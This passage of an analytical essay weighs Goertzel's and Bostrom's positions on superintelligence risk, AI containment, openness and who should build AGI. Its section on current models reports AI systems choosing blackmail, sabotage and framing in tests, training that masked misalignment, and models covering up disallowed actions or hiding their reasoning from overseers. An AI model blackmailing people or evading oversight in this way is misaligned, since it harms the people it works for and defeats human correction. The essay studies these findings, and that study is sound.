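Goertzel also suspects that nearly all superintelligences will converge on a few universal values, such as "Joy, Growth and Choice". He concedes that these are abstract enough to cover many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent. Goertzel and Pitt had already written in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that a method of guaranteeing friendliness seemed unlikely. A good upbringing may make an AI more likely to be friendly, but Goertzel gives reasons to doubt that its effects would last.

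### A model of the disagreement

Baum and colleagues tried to turn the dispute into numbers. Seth Baum had once run a survey of AI experts with Goertzel, who also commented on a draft of their paper. In their model a catastrophe needs six things to happen:

- A self-improving AI that becomes a superintelligence is possible.
- Somebody builds one and it takes off.
- People fail to contain it.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
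- It fails to give itself safe goals.
- Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it.

The total risk is the product of the six probabilities. The authors set the first, second and last to 1 for convenience, because their version of the dispute concerns only the other three. They then estimated those three under each man's view and decided how much weight to give each view.

| | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted result |
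|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a chance of catastrophe of about 0.51 for Bostrom, 0.10 for Goertzel and 0.25 with Baum and colleagues' own weights. Baum and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, mainly for illustration and with little effort, and they warn that many could be off by several orders of magnitude. They thought it far from certain that anyone would build a self-improving AI, so 0.25 was probably too high. They also note that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could justify extensive regulation, which Goertzel opposed.

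The authors sided with Bostrom on whether an AI would keep its goals, because they saw no reason for all AIs to converge on the same values. They leaned toward Goertzel on whether people could teach an AI human values, because AIs could already learn complex tasks such as recognizing faces, and because almost all people have acceptable values while almost none could take over the world. The comparison with humans is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because an AI may think very differently from a person.

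Baum and colleagues put 90 per cent of the weight on the sordid stumble, largely because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people by lying. If someone reversed that weighting because of what today's AIs can do, the chance that containment fails would become 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the total would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.29. Putting full weight on Bostrom's view of teaching instead would raise the total to about 0.42.

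In this model, teaching matters much more than deception, mostly because of the numbers the authors picked. They set the two views only 0.1 apart on containment, at 0.6 and 0.5, because spotting an AI's bad values is just one part of containing it. If they had used 0.9 and 0.2, reversing the weight would have raised the total from about 0.13 to 0.41.

The model also leaves out the danger that Goertzel's own theory makes most pressing, which is that an AI with good values could later drift toward bad ones. Baum and colleagues mention this possibility, but their formula requires every condition to hold, so it allows no catastrophe if people give the AI safe goals. If one well-taught AI in five later drifted into dangerous goals, and Goertzel's other numbers stayed the same, the risk would be 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.16 instead of 0.10.

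Baum and colleagues apply the model to confinement, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world, for example by keeping it off the internet and inside a cage that blocks radio signals. Bostrom favoured strict isolation. Confinement makes containment more likely to succeed, but it may also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it would learn their values. Goertzel and Pitt had argued that an AI in close touch with human minds was less likely to develop in an unwanted direction. With Baum and colleagues' weights, confinement that cut the chance of a containment failure by a tenth would stop being worthwhile if it raised the chance of a teaching failure from 0.55 to more than about 0.61. They suggest that developers might avoid the trade-off by putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement. This would work only if an AI can learn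 values from records alone.

### What training has done to current models

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which taught it little about how to behave when using tools to act on its own. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various materials and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

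Without extra training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers did just as well with conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and these needed only a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples. In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

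These results support Goertzel's view that people can teach values to an AI and that it can apply them in situations unlike those in which it learned them. They give less support to his view that this requires live contact, since the models learned from text, much of it written by other AIs. If teaching through text also works for more capable systems, Baum and colleagues' trade-off may be milder than it looked in 2017.

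The results also show how developers can mislead themselves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The test stopped being a good guide to Sonnet 4.5's behavior, though the model need not have deceived anyone.

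Training can reduce deception too, at least where researchers know how to measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, worked on tests the agents had not trained against, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the study provides little evidence about flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

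It remains uncertain how far good values carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment and distrust*, Reece (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment. Pachocki argues that as AIs get smarter, they meet situations less and less like their training and may fail to apply their values there. This is close to Sotala's degrees of freedom thesis. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

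The sordid stumble idea has held up fairly well so far. The models in the blackmail test wrote out their reasons, and researchers noticed the problem and worked on it, much as Goertzel had hoped. But the reason Baum and colleagues gave for their 90 per cent weight is out of date. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. People caught those attempts, but nobody can count any that succeeded. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which gives people less to check. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

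In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of their alignment training or safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

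## Who should build advanced AI, and was Goertzel right about who would?

If nobody can be sure of noticing that an AI has bad values, it matters who builds it and who checks their work. Goertzel thought Bostrom wanted a tiny group to build it in secret. His main evidence was a page in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about states building a superintelligence together. Bostrom writes that such a project would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", and that its scientists might have to live in physical isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. He adds that all of humanity could in principle sponsor the project, for example through the UN General Assembly, while it employed only one scientist.

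Goertzel took this as a recommendation that the world's governments control AGI research and give it to an elite, and he joked that the one scientist might be Yudkowsky. He calls this outlook "Friendly AI vanguardism". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit, and vanguardists think it is so hard to build that the world should trust only a few exceptionally rational and intelligent people to try.

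In context, Bostrom describes what an international project would need if states ever set one up. He says this level of security may be nearly unattainable at present, and he doesn't say there that anyone should forbid other projects. Goertzel's quotation leaves out Bostrom's reason for the secrecy, which is that the work has security implications. Bostrom uses the lone scientist only to illustrate that broad collaboration means many people having a say in a project's aims, not necessarily many researchers.

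For now, Bostrom suggests something much milder. He worries that a formal collaboration would be hard to set up so early and might speed up AI, so he proposes a moral norm, the common good principle. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could follow it by promising to share with everyone any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year.

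Goertzel had better evidence in another passage, where Bostrom suggests that progress on controlling a superintelligence may depend on "extreme levels of intellectual performance" even more than building one does. That would be a reason to prefer a few brilliant people to a large, open community. So Goertzel was wrong about what Bostrom recommended, but right that the book leans toward a small elite.

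Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and educational technology developer, told Goertzel that restricting AGI to a chosen few was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had the guns and money would control the few. Bostrom addresses part of this problem. He argues that a superintelligence project puts everyone at risk, so fairness requires that everyone share the gains. He also discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligence that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, which would stop a few programmers from imposing their own values. But people outside an isolated project would have to trust that the team was building that kind of AI.

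Goertzel also thought the project would never happen. He had lived in the Washington area for nine years and worked with government agencies, and he couldn't imagine a global consortium of them running it. He pointed out that governments already struggle to control nuclear weapons, even though those need special materials and have no obvious commercial use. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, includes Miles Brundage's point that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long, incremental slog.

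### Open source and many AGIs

Goertzel and Pitt argued for open development in 2012. They cite a saying from open-source software, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and argue that a closed team gets much less criticism. They add that secrecy may not keep the technology safe, since outsiders could seize it by force or a team member could defect. They admit that their preference for openness rests on intuition and that neither approach is a panacea.

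Four of Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations are about designing and raising the AI. Developers should make it able to learn ethics, teach it in ways that suit its stage of development, give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy, and keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. Others are about the world around it. Goertzel and Pitt want close links between AGI and the "Global Brain", humanity and its computers as one large network. They also want discussion that builds consensus between opposing views, a community of AGIs that support each other, and ethical theory that advances along with the software. They want people to develop advanced AGI soon, before there is so much technical infrastructure that groups with little interest in ethics can rush ahead by brute force.

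The obvious danger of open source is that a terrorist or dictator could copy the code and misuse it. Goertzel and Pitt reply that plenty of knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public, yet terrorist groups make little use of it. The people who join such groups usually can't turn published research into working systems. This observation about the past is sensible, but Goertzel and Pitt concede that they can't estimate how much protection it gives.

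Goertzel expected open development to produce many AGIs in different places, which would have to coordinate and might eventually merge. He guessed that this would be safer than a single AGI. Bostrom feared that rivalry after superintelligence arrived could bring wars and technology races, or competition that erodes human values. Having several AGIs would protect people only if some of the stronger ones aimed to protect them, because AGIs could keep each other in check and still take the resources that humans need.

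Goertzel and Pitt didn't expect governments to ban AGI successfully. Before a dramatic achievement convinced the public that human-level AI was near, a ban would have to separate AGI from ordinary useful software, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for telling them apart. After such an achievement, some countries would see too much to gain from AGI to stop developing it. A failed ban could be worse than no ban, because it might move the work to countries that cared less about ethics.

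### Taking risks, and building a nanny

Goertzel's attitude to risk comes partly from Max More, a founding philosopher of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a plausible risk until further evidence shows that they can relax. More's proactionary principle instead places a high value on the freedom to innovate. Anyone who proposes a restriction should account for its downsides, including lost opportunities, and keep it in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

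In his lectures, Goertzel imagines a caveman warning that farming could kill everybody. The caveman might have been right that this was possible, Goertzel says, but humanity did not get beyond apehood by being precautionary. The example is weak because a failed farm would have killed one group and left others to try something else, while a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone. More's principle doesn't clearly favour Goertzel either. A severe restriction may be proportionate to an unlikely harm if the harm is big enough, and Goertzel concedes that Bostrom might argue this.

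His stronger argument is that delaying AGI is also dangerous. As technology advances, people need less specialized knowledge to do great damage, and he worried particularly about engineered pathogens. He thought AGI might stop such attacks, and that Bostrom gave this possibility too little attention. He put the odds of AGI saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons at "pretty high" and the odds of it killing everyone at "not that high", but admitted that both were subjective. The argument depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers, and doing so before the attacks come.

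This protection could take the form of an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would temporarily guard humanity against its own technology while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. Goertzel had proposed it in a 2012 paper on whether humanity should build one "to delay the Singularity until it's better understood". The Nanny would be a form of central control, although elsewhere in the 2015 essay he rejects a global police state as ethically questionable and unlikely to work. He accepts that the Nanny would in a sense be "a kind of 'police state'", but argues that it would be very different from historical ones because it would also be compassionate, end material scarcity and rationally pursue a good future. He suggests that it might emerge half-spontaneously from AI tools that many groups use to watch the world.

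This answer assumes someone has already solved the problem Bostrom worries about. Before giving the Nanny that much power, people would need to know that it was compassionate and would give the power up later. Tsegaye's question about who controls the few applies here too. The proposal also shows that Goertzel was open to slowing AI down. He objected mainly to governments and a human elite doing it.

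### Whose goals, and whose power?

Goertzel thought much of the disagreement came from people answering different questions, depending on whether they had in mind goals for themselves and their families, goals for humanity, or cosmic goals such as spreading life, joy and discovery through the universe. In 2015 he expected to be alive for AGI if it came in 2030 but probably not if it came in 2300, so the date mattered a lot to him personally. It might matter much less to humanity, unless people needed AGI's help to survive that long.

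Goertzel also distinguishes between asking what to do alone, what to persuade others to do, and what an all-powerful world dictator should do. He says Bostrom mostly asks what a dictator should do for humanity. Goertzel's answer is that the dictator should probably slow technology in general, and should single out AGI only if it really is the greatest existential risk. He thinks people with ordinary influence should aim for a balance of fast and careful development, because somebody else may rush ahead irresponsibly.

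This explains how Bostrom can call for caution and Goertzel can call it impractical without contradicting him. But they also disagree about how likely disaster is, and sorting goals won't settle that. Power is also less fixed than Goertzel suggests. He points out that even Barack Obama couldn't close the Guantanamo prison. But people with limited power can still agree on laws and norms, and Bostrom offered the common good principle as a start.

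Bostrom's later work shows how much the choice of goals can matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, a person might have 40 years left but expect 1,000 if superintelligence went well. That person would live longer on average by taking the gamble at any risk of death below 96 per cent.

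People care about more than average lifespan. In his 2014 book, Bostrom guessed that most people would choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, and the new models in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow for this kind of caution. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's preface warns that he has left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk, along with other important factors. So he hasn't withdrawn the 2014 book's argument, which was mainly about humanity's long-term future.

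### Goertzel's forecasts in late 2026

In 2015, Goertzel forecast human-level AGI in one to two decades, which means between 2025 and 2035. The experts in the surveys Bostrom cited expected it around the middle of the century on average. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel predicted it for roughly 2029, possibly a little sooner. MIRI is less definite in its position statement, updated in December 2025. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Nobody can score Goertzel's 2015 forecast yet, but it looks much better than the survey average.

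He has been less accurate about how AGI would arrive. In 2025 he wrote that scaled-up language models would "of course" not produce it. But the leading systems of late 2026 grew out of language models, and in a 2026 post Goertzel says that each generation of coding agent helps build the next. He could fairly reply that companies have done more than make the models bigger. Still, he had backed a different design, first OpenCog and now its successor, Hyperon, and neither has taken the lead.

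Goertzel was right that large companies, rather than a UN project, would lead the development of advanced AI, though in 2015 he was partly describing what was already happening. He named Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM, but not OpenAI, which was only just starting, or Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. He hoped OpenCog would help shift AGI development away from big companies toward volunteers, universities and startups, but that hasn't happened.

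Open AI has arrived in a form Goertzel didn't describe. Companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including people with bad intentions. But companies usually train these models without the public taking part, so the wider world has had little say in how they are made. The best open-weight models, among them the Kimi series from the Chinese company Moonshot, are some months behind the best closed ones.

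Goertzel suspected that malicious groups would make much slower progress on AI than ordinary developers. But such groups no longer have to develop AI themselves, because they can download a capable open model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) counts the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the technology's serious risks.

Goertzel's forecast was about whether such groups would build a massively destructive AGI first. Misuse of this kind wouldn't refute it, because attackers can use other people's models without building better ones. But the spread of capable models weakens his and Pitt's stated reason for feeling safe, which was that attackers lacked the skill to turn public knowledge into working systems, since a capable model can supply some of that skill.

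### What each side wants now

The charge of vanguardism fits MIRI less well than it once did. According to Goertzel, MIRI first planned for a brilliant team to build a Friendly AI in secret, and in 2000 Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was creating for AGI. Today MIRI calls for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to prevent the extinction it expects. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon discussed options that included tracking chips, setting thresholds for training, conducting inspections and negotiating an agreement between the US and China. Rules like these would restrain elite teams along with everyone else, so Goertzel's stronger objection to them is about feasibility.

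The companies have started asking for restraint too. In the same essay, published in September, Amodei argued that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two days later, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) granted that the risks were real, that developers were taking too little care and that much of what Amodei and his supporters said was reasonable. He thought the difference since Bostrom's book was that the warnings now came from practical people working on real AI systems. But he saw their sincere worry as mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism.

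Goertzel attributes these mixed motives to a conflict in human nature between looking after oneself and serving the group. He says people, himself included, hide this conflict from themselves with flattering stories. He may well be right about the motives, but whether a slowdown would make AI safer doesn't depend on them. He also has a competing system to promote, so a reader who dismissed Amodei for self-interest would have to dismiss Goertzel too.

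Goertzel gives a better argument against a pause in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, another post from 2026. Inspectors can verify a pause only if AGI needs huge, easily spotted data centres, and he says Hyperon could run on ordinary computers scattered around the world. If he is right, a treaty based on tracking chips would eventually fail. But Hyperon hasn't yet shown that it can match the systems that need those data centres, so for now inspectors would still have data centres to inspect.

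The same post shows that he has become more worried about openness. He calls ordinary open weights "trivially forkable", since anyone can download a model, train away its safety features and run it alone. He now wants a decentralized network whose intelligence depends on many connected agents and a shared model of the world, so that a stolen copy would soon fall behind. He also says that Hyperon's goal system will help it preserve its goals as it modifies itself. In 2015 he told people to stop looking for an AGI that would provably keep its first goals forever. This is less ambitious than a proof, but it suggests that he, too, sees some danger in letting an AI's goals drift.

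Goertzel acknowledges that the plan has weaknesses, since rich participants could capture the network's government and a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's abilities elsewhere. His most serious example is a group whose AGI is only a tenth as intelligent as the network but good enough at biology to design a weapon that kills most of humanity. The group would need only a brief advantage in that one field, while the defenders would have to be ready in every field. He replies that secrecy in big companies wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because others can steal or reverse-engineer their systems.
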